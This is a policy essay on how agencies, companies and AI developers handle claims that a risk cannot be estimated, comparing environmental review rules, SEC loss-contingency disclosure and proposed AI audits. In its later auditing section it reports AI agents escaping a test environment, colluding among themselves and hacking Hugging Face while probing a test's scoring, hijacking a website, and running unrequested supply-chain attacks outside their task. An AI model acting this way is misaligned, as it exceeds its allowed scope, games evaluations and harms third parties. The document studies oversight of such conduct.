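One commenter asked the council to find out whether agencies were resisting worst-case analysis because they did not want to admit the harm their preferred programmes could do. The council replied that the new rule would not offer such agencies "an escape route". They had to evaluate the harm whenever information was missing, even if they lacked credible evidence at the outset, and the evaluation itself had to be based on credible evidence. The rule applied only to full impact statements, so an agency did not have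 to follow it if it decided in a shorter environmental assessment that a project would have no significant effects.

The council also stopped requiring officials to weigh the need for a project against its risks while they prepared the statement. It thought they should do this when they made the final decision, with the finished statement in front of them. They could then approve the project, cancel it or wait for better information.

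### Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, continued to require worst-case analyses after the repeal. O'Meara (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, describes two cases in which the court held that the duty came from earlier court decisions and not only from the council's 1978 rule. But the council said that those decisions had required only a good-faith effort to describe foreseeable effects, and that the council itself had invented worst-case analysis.

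One of the two cases concerned a ski resort planned for Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion, the state's game department estimated that more than 30,000 mule deer lived in the affected area and warned that the herd could shrink by over half, while the US Forest Service expected a loss of about 15%. The Forest Service admitted that effects outside the resort were hard to estimate, because nobody knew which private land would be developed. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Forest Service had difficulty getting adequate information about the herd, it had to analyse the worst case.

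In 1989, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an impact statement need not include a worst-case analysis or a final, detailed plan for reducing the harm, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. The Court found that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for changing its rule on worst-case analysis and deferred to its judgement. Agencies still had to discuss unlikely but severe harm, based on scientific evidence.

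The Sandy Butte statement shows that an agency can convey a serious risk without a worst-case analysis. The Forest Service reported the state's view alongside its own, so readers could see that, for a herd of 30,000, the experts' estimates ranged from a loss of about 4,500 deer to one of more than 15,000.

### A missing method and a missing record

Later litigation over gas terminals in Texas challenged an agency's claim that no accepted method existed. In 2019 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved several terminals for exporting liquefied natural gas from the Brownsville Shipping Channel. Its impact statements gave the amount of greenhouse gas the projects would emit, but FERC wrote that it was "unable to determine the significance" of their contribution to climate change because there was "no universally accepted methodology" for tracing physical effects to a single project.

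Residents, environmental groups and a nearby city argued that the rule on missing information required FERC to use a generally accepted method anyway. They suggested the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage that greenhouse gas emissions cause. FERC had three objections:

- Experts did not agree on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one.
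- The tool did not measure a project's actual effects on the environment.
- Nobody had established how many dollars of damage were "significant".

The disagreement over the discount rate matters a great deal. At a rate of r per year, damage of D dollars in t years has a present value of

D / (1 + r)^t.

Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at a discount rate of 2%, but only about $7,600 at 5%. An agency can deal with this by publishing results for several rates, which shows readers how much the result depends on the rate.

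The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its judges asked whether FERC's analysis was "arbitrary and capricious", which meant checking that FERC had examined the relevant data, given a satisfactory explanation and answered opposing views. They did not decide for themselves which scientific method was best. Courts applying this standard do not "flyspeck" an impact statement for minor faults.

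FERC still lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Vecinos para el Bienestar de la Comunidad Costera v. FERC* (2021). The judges found that the rule seemed to apply because FERC itself had said that the means of getting the information were unknown, but FERC had not discussed or even cited the rule. They suggested that FERC might have used a range of discount rates and set its own criteria for significance. They did not order FERC to do this, but told it to explain whether the rule required the social cost of carbon or another method and, if not, why not. They left the approvals in force because they thought FERC could probably correct its analysis and reach the same result.

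The rule affected the outcome. In 2016 the same court had accepted FERC's three objections in a case where nobody raised the rule. FERC's test was also stricter than the rule's. FERC wanted a "universally accepted" method, and very few exist, but the rule required only one that scientists generally accept.

FERC approved the projects again in 2023. This time it published the social cost of their emissions but still declined to say whether the emissions were significant. E&E News' *DC Circuit LNG fight showcases rift on social cost of carbon* reports that the government's lawyer called using the social cost of carbon to judge a single project "an off-label use", because its developers had designed it for rulemaking.

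FERC won this point in the D.C. Circuit's *City of Port Isabel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2024). The judges accepted its explanation that no criteria existed for deciding which dollar amounts were significant. A finding based on the tool would therefore not rest on a generally accepted method, so the rule did not require FERC to make one. The opponents pointed out that FERC used its own judgement to decide whether harm to wetlands or wildlife was significant. The judges considered this irrelevant because they were deciding only whether the rule required FERC to use the tool, not whether FERC could use it.

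In another case, FERC had called a project's emissions insignificant without using a formula, because they would raise the national total by only 0.000006%. The opponents argued that FERC could also recognise a significant amount without one. The court could not consider this argument because the opponents had not made it to FERC first, but it is still a good one. FERC had measured the emissions and put a price on the damage. It lacked only a threshold for significance, just as Meta lacked one for "significant" uplift.

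In the same ruling, however, the judges rejected FERC's claim that data were missing. FERC had left out readings from an air-quality monitor near the terminals that showed possible breaches of the national limit for fine particles. It said the monitor did not have three years of data when the analysis was completed, but the judges found that it had about three years and three months. One of the terminal companies offered a better reason, that three years of data had not yet been validated and published. The judges gave this no weight because FERC had not said it in its orders.

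Judges are much less willing to decide whether a scientific method is good enough than to check dates to see whether a record exists, so an agency that claims to lack a method mainly has to explain itself coherently. The lawsuits forced the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to answer its critics and publish the dollar figures, but not to say whether the emissions were significant.

The 2024 ruling also cancelled the approvals because of other flaws. In March 2025 the court reversed the cancellation and let the approvals stand while FERC did more work, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *City of Port Isabel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Venable's *FERC's New LNG Order Reflects Trump Administration Priorities* (2025) reports that FERC reaffirmed them later that year.

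An agency is the first judge of its own claim that information is unavailable. The public can normally challenge that claim when the agency publishes a draft statement for comment, and a court reviews it only if somebody sues. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court made this review even more deferential by telling courts to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions.

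### The withdrawal of the rule in 2025

The council's power to bind other agencies rested on a 1977 order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A month later, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all the council's regulations under the Act, including the one on missing information, effective 11 April. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the decision. The council's stated reason was that it lacked the authority to issue binding rules, not that agencies should stop evaluating harm when information is missing.

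The Act itself still requires agencies to publish a detailed statement for projects with significant effects, use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of their work. But each agency now follows its own procedures, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as the main framework for environmental reviews.

These procedures differ considerably in what they require when information is missing. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, kept all four parts of the old explanation in its own rule. It must state that the information is unavailable, explain its relevance, summarise the scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods (TVA, 2020).

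NASA kept much less in *Integrity and completeness of information* (2026), a rule published in July. The rule requires NASA to do new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. If NASA cannot get the information at a reasonable cost, or nobody knows how to get it, the agency only has to make clear that the information is lacking. It can then leave out why the information matters and how serious the harm might be, unless a court decides that the Act itself requires more.

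## Accounting rules for losses that cannot be estimated

US accounting rules have long let companies state that information is lacking, roughly as NASA may now do. A company facing a lawsuit must tell investors how much it might lose, but it may say so if it cannot estimate the amount. In 2010 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, began challenging companies that said this without good grounds.

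### When a company has to report a loss

The rule, ASC 450-20, dates from 1975 and comes from a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). It sorts possible losses into three classes. According to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*, a loss is "probable" if the event that would cause it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if the chance is in between. FASB gives no percentages, so companies must use judgement, much as developers do when they call a risk "unlikely" under the EU code.

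A company deducts a loss from its profit straight away if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Otherwise it deducts nothing, but it must still describe the case in the notes to its accounts if a loss is at least reasonably possible. The SEC's *Sample Letter Sent to Public Companies on Accounting and Disclosure Issues* (2010) reminded finance chiefs that this note must either estimate the possible loss or range of loss or "state that such an estimate cannot be ...".

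Suppose a company expects to lose a lawsuit and to pay between $50 million and $400 million, and no amount in that range looks more likely than any other. Under the rule given in *Litigation Contingency Reporting* (Young and Carnall, 2011), a public discussion between a lawyer and the chief accountant of the SEC division that reviews company filings, the company books the minimum and discloses the maximum. It deducts $50 million from its profit and tells investors that it could lose up to $350 million more. If it later settles for $300 million, it books the other $250 million then. The table shows how the result changes with the company's view of the case.

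| The company's view | Amount it books | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss probable, $50–400 million, no best estimate | $50 million | A possible further loss of up to $350 million |
| Loss probable, best estimate $120 million | $120 million | A possible further loss of up to $280 million |
| Loss reasonably possible, $50–400 million | Nothing | The range |
| Loss probable or reasonably possible, but no estimate possible | Nothing | The nature of the case, and a statement that it cannot make an estimate |
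| Loss remote | Nothing | Usually nothing |

Booking the minimum makes a company's finances look better than they should. If every amount between $50 million and $400 million is equally likely, the average loss is $225 million, but the company books only $50 million. Still, the rule stops a company from using doubt about the worst case as a reason to report nothing. Wayne Carnall, the SEC accountant, said that a company that knows it will pay at least some amount must book that amount even if it has no idea of the upper end. METR was in this position with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had a rough lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit. A developer that followed the accounting rule would treat such a model as having at least the lower level of ability and disclose that the maximum was unknown.

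A single lawsuit can also fall into all three classes. A company sued for an enormous sum may expect to pay a little, think it could have to pay several times as much, and regard the rest of the claim as remote. Carnall was once sued for a billion dollars in Indonesia, and said he would have classed that as remote. A developer could divide a capability in the same way, saying that its model probably helps a novice plan an attack, possibly helps with the laboratory work, and has only a remote chance of designing a new pathogen.

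### The same statement, period after period

Investors complained to FASB that large settlements took them by surprise. EisnerAmper's *Disclosure of Possible Losses* (2011) reports Carnall's observation that companies said "period after period" that they couldn't estimate the loss from a lawsuit, then disclosed the settlement and booked it in the same period. Carnall also told a conference that companies' filings had "pages and pages of information" while "saying very little" (Insurance Journal, 2010).

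Some companies explained that they could not determine the loss with certainty, precision or confidence. Carnall accepted that this was true but found no basis for this reason in the standard, which requires only an estimate or a range, without certainty. The companies had applied a stricter test than the standard's. Meta did the same in its footnote about "definitive quantitative metrics", as did the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission when it looked for a "universally accepted" method.

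Capital One used a subtler excuse, writing that it could not give a "meaningful" range of losses for many of its lawsuits. The SEC staff pointed out that the standard does not use this word, and that even a very wide range can be required and useful to investors. The bank replied that in future it would write "estimate", and would either give one or state that it could not. This removed a bad excuse for leaving out a range, but did not commit the bank to giving any new numbers.

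### What the SEC staff asked companies to show

The staff began with large financial institutions, which faced many claims over mortgages after the financial crisis. Deloitte's *SECeason's Greetings!* (2010) reports that the staff expected companies to try to estimate a loss before concluding that they could not. Hunsaker's slides for banks, *Areas of Frequent Staff Comment* (2010), list the phrases "with certainty" and "with confidence" as likely to attract questions. The slides suggest that a bank facing claims that could force it to buy back faulty mortgages discuss the possible further loss or explicitly disclose why it cannot estimate it. Giving a reason goes beyond the accounting rule, which requires only a statement that no estimate can be made.

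In an undated comment letter quoted by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, SEC staff questioned a company about each lawsuit without an estimate. They asked what procedures it followed every quarter to try to develop a range, which specific factors prevented it from doing so, and when it expected those factors to go away.

These would be good questions to ask an AI developer. OpenAI, for example, did not say in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex what was delaying a better test of long-range autonomy or when it expected to have one. A date is useful even if the developer misses it, because outsiders can then ask again.

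The staff did not demand a figure for every case. A company with ten lawsuits could give a range for the ones it could estimate and say that it could not estimate the others. It could also combine its estimates so that opponents would not learn what it thought of a particular claim. Young and Carnall noted that this is harder for a small company with only one lawsuit, because the total is then the estimate for that lawsuit. Carnall also admitted that a total can be hard to interpret, because readers don't know which cases it covers.

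Some losses are calculated by a formula, such as a fine per unit of pollution. When a company could not give a total for such a loss, the staff asked for the variables and their ranges so that investors could gauge the exposure themselves.

The staff also considered how long a case had been running. Carnall did not expect an estimate a week or two into a lawsuit, but said he would be "far more skeptical as time goes on". According to Deloitte, the staff set no deadline but expected more numbers as a case neared its end. When a company announced a large settlement, they could review its earlier filings and ask why it had not warned investors. They also sometimes compared the filings of companies involved in the same matter and asked about discrepancies. A company will struggle to argue that a joint liability cannot be estimated if another defendant has estimated its own share.

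### Reasons given in confidence

A company may have a good explanation for not estimating a loss from a lawsuit, but not want its opponent to read it. Nili Shah, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said the staff did not insist that a company publicly disclose which lawsuits it could estimate losses for, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. But the staff might ask for information to understand management's reasoning, which the company could submit confidentially.

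Investors therefore saw a total and a statement that it left out some cases, while the regulator could examine the reasons. Similarly, under the EU code, the AI Office receives a fuller report than the public. The SEC was more open in one respect, because its correspondence with companies became public. An investor could read the staff's question and see that the company had answered it, even when the company kept the sensitive details private.

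Carnall said the staff wanted each company to document the basis for its position, including a reason for leaving a number unchanged, but did not aim to second-guess companies. A company could therefore satisfy the staff with a careful explanation and still be badly wrong about the loss.

### What changed in company filings

By January 2011 Carnall had reported that most of the companies his staff had challenged had agreed to disclose more, and that some had already published ranges in their quarterly reports. The big banks' next annual reports contained many more figures. Posner's *SEC Focus on Loss Contingency Disclosure* cites a New York Times article that puts JPMorgan's possible legal losses at $4.5 billion. Morgan Stanley was the only big bank in the article that declined to give an overall figure, but it gave separate estimates for two lawsuits, totaling up to $518 million. One executive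 called the SEC's reminders "forceful".

This is good evidence that many of the banks could have produced estimates earlier, since the accounting rule had not changed. It is weak evidence about other companies, because Carnall's division oversaw more than 12,000 companies and the press looked mainly at the largest banks.

Investors could still learn of a large claim only when the other side filed it. In August 2011 the insurer AIG sued Bank of America, and the bank's shares fell by more than 20% that day. The bank had not mentioned the threatened lawsuit in a quarterly filing four days earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG Suit Against Bank of America Raises Disclosure Issues* (2011). Some lawyers thought the omission might have been justified, and the SEC had given banks more leeway on whether to disclose threatened lawsuits and early-stage cases.

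### Why FASB dropped its plan for wider disclosure

FASB had been trying to change the rule itself. Its first draft, in June 2008, would have required a company facing a claim with no stated amount to publish its best estimate of the most it could lose and to describe the most likely outcome. Lawyers were alarmed, because if a company predicted in its accounts that it would lose, that prediction might be read to the jury.

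At meetings in March 2009, the two sides broadly agreed that companies should describe a dispute and leave predictions to the reader. They discussed, for example, a manufacturer that failed to deliver $1 million of goods after lightning struck its factory. If the company reports the size of the contract and both parties' arguments, investors can judge the case without knowing what the company expects. A developer can do something similar by publishing full test results, but only if the tests exist.

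FASB's second draft, in July 2010, still asked companies to disclose the amount they had booked for a lawsuit. An association of corporate lawyers objected that "no plaintiff would rationally settle for a lower amount". Mondaq's *FASB Provides Update on Proposed Changes to Loss Contingency Standard* reports more than 200 comment letters on this draft, many of which recommended no change. Leslie Seidman, FASB's acting chair, first wanted to rule out poor compliance with the existing rule as the real problem. FASB told its staff to find out what the SEC and the audit regulator were doing about compliance. It dropped the project in July 2012.

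The lawyers' objection was strongest against publishing the amount booked for a single case, and weaker against ranges and totals, which banks were by then publishing. But FASB also dropped a proposal that matters more for AI, a requirement in the 2010 draft that companies disclose some remote losses if they could be severe. Under the rule that survived, a company can usually ignore a loss once it judges the chance to be slight, however large the loss would be. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion in one case and a 60% chance of losing $50 million in another. The expected loss is $100 million in the first case and $30 million in the second, yet the company might report only the second. A similar rule for AI would exclude many of the catastrophes that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

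### The international standards

Companies in the EU and many other places follow standards from the International Accounting Standards Board, which leave less room for omitting an estimate. Its standard on uncertain liabilities, IAS 37, states that a company will be able to determine a range of possible outcomes "except in extremely rare cases", and can therefore make an estimate reliable enough to book. It also states that estimates are a normal part of accounting and do not make accounts unreliable. In the example above, if every amount in the range were equally likely, a company following IAS 37 would usually book the midpoint, $225 million, instead of $50 million.

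In these rare cases, a company records no amount for the liability, but it must describe the liability and, "where practicable", estimate its financial effect. If it omits the estimate because it is not practicable, it must say so.

A separate standard, IAS 8, defines the related word "impracticable" to mean that a company "cannot apply" a requirement "after making every reasonable effort to do so". The board wrote this definition mainly for companies restating old accounts under a new policy, and IAS 37 does not formally adopt it for lawsuits. It is still a useful criterion for AI developers because it depends on what the developer has done. A developer that had never tried to build a test could hardly claim that the estimate was impracticable. The American environmental rule, by contrast, excused an agency from obtaining information if the cost was exorbitant, so an agency could sometimes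 rely on a price quotation.

Under IAS 37, readers can also tell whether a company is withholding an estimate or has none. In extremely rare cases, a company may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the company's position in a dispute. It must then describe the general nature of the dispute and disclose that it has withheld information and why.

### The auditor's part

An outside auditor checks a public company's accounts, including what the company says about lawsuits. *AS 2505*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, says auditors ordinarily lack the legal skills to judge a case, so the auditor asks management to send a letter of inquiry to the company's lawyers. If the lawyers refuse to provide the information, the auditor cannot give the accounts a clean opinion.

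The lawyers often answer cautiously. Under an old agreement between lawyers and auditors, known as the "treaty", a lawyer should not give an auditor a prediction or estimate unless the risk of being wrong is slight. Michael Young, the lawyer in the discussion with Carnall, added that in many courts, a company's conversation with its lawyer loses privilege once the company tells its auditor about it. The company's opponent might then be able to demand the details. So an auditor can end up checking an estimate without hearing from the people who know the case best.

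Carnall said the treaty did not excuse a company from disclosing what the accounting rule requires. Chief accountants had told him their lawyers would not let them edit the note on lawsuits, and he urged management to "take back the financial statements". In December 2010 the PCAOB (2010) also warned auditors that claims over mortgages and foreclosures could affect the accounts they were checking. The auditor's position had not changed, but auditors could now less easily accept "cannot be estimated" as routine wording.

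### Lawsuits end, and they have precedents

The US rule, as Deloitte quotes it, defines the uncertainty about a loss as one that "will ultimately be resolved". A lawsuit ends in a payment, a dismissal or a verdict, and the SEC staff can compare that result with what the company said beforehand. Much of their leverage came from this comparison. A developer's claim that nobody can measure a model's ability to help with a weapon may never be resolved. The developer may withdraw the model before anyone finds a good test, and the absence of an attack would not show that the model could not have helped with one.

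Lawyers also know what courts have awarded for similar injuries and what the other side is demanding, even if the demand is inflated. A developer has no such record for an ability that no earlier model had. The claim in IAS 37 that a range is almost always possible therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to AI. It is more plausible for abilities that improve gradually, where older models provide a record, than for help with a kind of weapon that nobody has yet built.

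The SEC staff's growing scepticism also needs adjusting for AI developers. A lawsuit can last for years, while a developer may replace a model within months and publish a new system card. If the time is counted afresh for each model, the developer can always say it has only just begun to study the problem. It makes more sense to count from when the developer first said it could not measure the capability, whichever model it was describing.

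Developers could also create something like a settlement date. If a company keeps an old model, it can run a better test on it a year later and publish the result next to its original statement. The result would show whether the company had been too optimistic when it had no estimate, and by how much, though it would not reveal the true risk.

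## Outside evaluators and auditors as judges of the claim

When a US public company tells investors it cannot estimate a loss, its outside auditor can ask why. No US law will require AI developers to hire an independent auditor until 2028. In 2026, though, companies and lawmakers planned several ways for outsiders to check developers' claims about their models.

### What an outsider would have to find out

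OpenAI said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. To check this claim, someone with access to the company's records could find out whether staff had tried to build a test, what they had spent on it and whether managers had turned down a proposal. This requires emails, budgets and interviews, but little knowledge of AI.

It takes a specialist to find out whether a usable method existed elsewhere. METR had published a time horizon for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about three months before. A specialist would have asked why OpenAI could not use that method. OpenAI might have replied that a time horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not whether it could keep up a secret operation for days. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether such an imperfect measure was better than none.

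Outsiders cannot tell from records whether the model had the capability. Someone has to test it, and the test may fail, as METR's did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders are therefore more likely to catch a developer that never tried to estimate the capability, or that hid a result, than one that tried honestly but badly.

### What access revealed about the Hugging Face attack

By late July 2026 the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked,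 not to steal the answers.

An outsider without OpenAI's records could hardly have established that motive or counted the agents that stayed out of the attack. OpenAI and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported on the attack that day, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have disclosed if no outsiders had been involved.

METR depended on OpenAI for computing credits as well as records. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used for the work came from the same family as the attacking models. METR had good reason to use a model, because checking 70,000 items at a minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks. But a model may miss behaviour that it shares with other models in its family. Investigators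 can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample or by running another company's model on the same records.

An investigator invited to study one incident at a company may also never hear about another. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, OpenAI officials had kept the incident quiet.

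### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to the company's systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its safety measures, report on incidents and assess during training whether models behave as intended. Prothom Alo reports that they would also have access to internal risk assessments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would "do the same" and would share more soon.

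Embedded evaluators would have the best access anyone has proposed for judging an impracticability claim. An embedded evaluator might learn that a team had dropped a biology test after alarming early results, or notice that nobody had scheduled one. If she noticed during training, the company might still have time to run a two-month laboratory trial, whereas an auditor who arrived a year later could only record that no trial was run.

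Access does not give outside evaluators the right to publish what they learn or to delay a release. For example, when METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in October, the company's redactions kept readers from checking most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to share the staff's view of what is feasible. Replacing them every two years or so would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

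### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law defines a large developer in the same way as California's SB 53, and it lets developers write their own safety frameworks.

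Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and public reports. If the developer departed from them in an important way, the auditor must describe the departure and explain the reason for it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run an uplift study for every new model, then skips one because it would take too long. The auditor would have to report the omission and the reason. If the developer had promised only "appropriate tests", the auditor might have nothing to report about the missing study.

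The auditor checks compliance with rules that include the same ban on misleading statements as SB 53, with the same good-faith exception. If a system card states that no method exists for making the estimate, the auditor can ask for evidence. A developer that omits the estimate without comment avoids this question, so the law may discourage the explanations that readers need.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of public documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid notes and copies. Under those conditions, the auditor would struggle to compare a system card with thousands of test results.

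The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions" and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if these officials ask for access to the report, the law lets the developer make certain redactions, for example to protect trade secrets. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives model reports nearly unredacted.

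Because the audit is yearly, a developer may have replaced a model before anyone reads that its estimate is missing. The auditor cannot stop a release. Only the attorney general can sue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A federal law could still override the Illinois rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in November. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

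### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws that became final on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. One of them, SB 813, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Once approved, it must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its methods.

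These summaries could be useful evidence when a developer claims that an estimate is impracticable. If an approved organisation reports that it tests for long-range autonomy, a developer will find it harder to claim that nobody can. The developer could still argue that the method is invalid, but would have to discuss a specific test.

Developers have a modest incentive to use these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system went through an audit under the state's standards, though the audit does not decide the case. But a developer that expects an unfavourable audit can choose not to commission one.

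The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. The law's text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit.

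AB 1405 has the most direct rule on gaps. The auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. If the scope includes a developer's biological tests and the developer withheld them, the auditor must report this. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it. The company can also agree on a narrow scope that leaves out a subject it would rather avoid.

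### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

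The accord includes Meta, which had not signed the EU code by the end of July. But if the external auditor's job is to check internal controls, a company could pass by following its own procedure for deciding that a risk cannot be measured, and the auditor would not need to judge whether the decision was right.

The table compares the four arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Embedded evaluators | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
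|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-level, including during training | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Depends on the agreement with the company | No enforceable right |
| Independence | Outside organisations, working inside the company | No financial interest on either side | No interest or relationship that would impair judgement | External auditor, with no enforceable standard |
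| Who pays | No terms in the reported pledges | The developer, whatever the result | Usually the company, whatever the result | No enforceable terms |
| Required skill | No standard in the reported pledges | Demonstrated competence and experience with AI safety specialists | Expertise suited to the audit | No enforceable standard |
| Publication | METR published its October findings with Anthropic's redactions | The developer publishes a redacted report | No duty to publish the audit report | No enforceable duty |
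| Estimates that nobody made | Evaluators could notice them early | Covered if the developer's framework promised them | Auditors must list them if they are within the scope | No enforceable rule |
| Stage reached | Anthropic had given METR access for an assessment, and OpenAI had made a pledge | Audits start in 2028 | Criteria due by 2028 and registry by 2029 | Signed |

### Objections to outside judges

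Too few people may be able to do this work. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool of auditors considerably, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. It suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the subject before 2028. Illinois also lets an audit firm hire specialists, so an accountant could check budgets and test schedules while a biologist judged whether a laboratory study was feasible. Such a team could judge whether a developer tried to make an estimate, but this arrangement would help less with capabilities that only a few dozen people in the world know how to test.

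Evaluators who depend on developers for access may avoid offending them. Free credits add to the problem, since $400,000 is a large sum for a non-profit but only 0.08% of the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as "large". A legal right of access, as in Illinois, reduces this dependence. The state could reduce it further by choosing the auditors and paying them from a fee on all large developers. Illinois already plans to charge such a fee to cover its administrative costs.

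A third objection is that auditors have no better methods than the companies they check. Citizen Portal reports that a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce, speaking at a hearing on AB 1405, called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. She warned that a registry without standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. A supporter of the bill compared AI audits to financial audits, saying that businesses could not work without audited accounts. That comparison is weak because financial auditors have detailed rules to apply. The final version of AB 1405 partly supports the Chamber's point, since it requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

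An auditor can discover that a developer ignored an existing test without devising a new one. Outside evaluators can also support a developer's claim that nobody can measure a capability. If three evaluators who have seen the company's work reach that conclusion separately, their view is much stronger evidence than the company's statement alone. This independence is difficult to achieve because there are few specialists, and people who trained together and use the same benchmarks may make the same mistake.

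Secrecy limits what outside evaluators and auditors can tell the public, but an evaluator can often publish an attestation that gives its verdict without the details. For example, the evaluator could state that the developer tried two methods, that both failed for a technical reason, and that it knows of no better method. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would no longer be relying on the developer alone.

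### Self-assessment, private audit and government review

The developer's own staff know the most about the model and can act fastest. But they also have the strongest reason to accept a convenient excuse, and a manager who wants to release the model may be able to overrule them. It makes sense for them to write the explanation, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it is good enough.

A private auditor can read a developer's records and question its staff. If the same firm audits several developers, it may know that a competitor recently ran a test that this developer says is impossible. Confidentiality agreements could stop the auditor from naming the competitor, but it could still refuse to endorse the claim. The developer, however, can ignore the auditor or, in most cases, hire another one.

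Government evaluators do not depend on fees from developers. They may also have access to classified information about weapons, which matters when a company says it cannot legally test for nuclear or biological risks. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results for a version of GPT-6 Astra that it had tested before release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack compromises software that the victim relies on. Nobody had asked the model for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task.

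The institute quantified a behaviour that a developer might have described only in words. The result does not show whether OpenAI had already measured that behaviour. The institute published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Public bodies can be as dependent as private ones on developers for access, because no UK law requires developers to hand over their models for testing.

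The EU's AI Office does have such a power, and it can also reject a developer's explanation and fine the developer, so it is better placed than any of the American arrangements to overrule a false claim of impracticability. It still needs enough specialists to recognise such a claim. It could use private evaluators for the technical work and make the decision itself.

Amodei proposed a similar division in June. He called for qualified third parties to run compulsory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he compared this to how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. An AI agency would sometimes lack the established test that an aircraft inspector usually has, so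 it would also need a rule for what a developer may do with a model while nobody can measure the danger.
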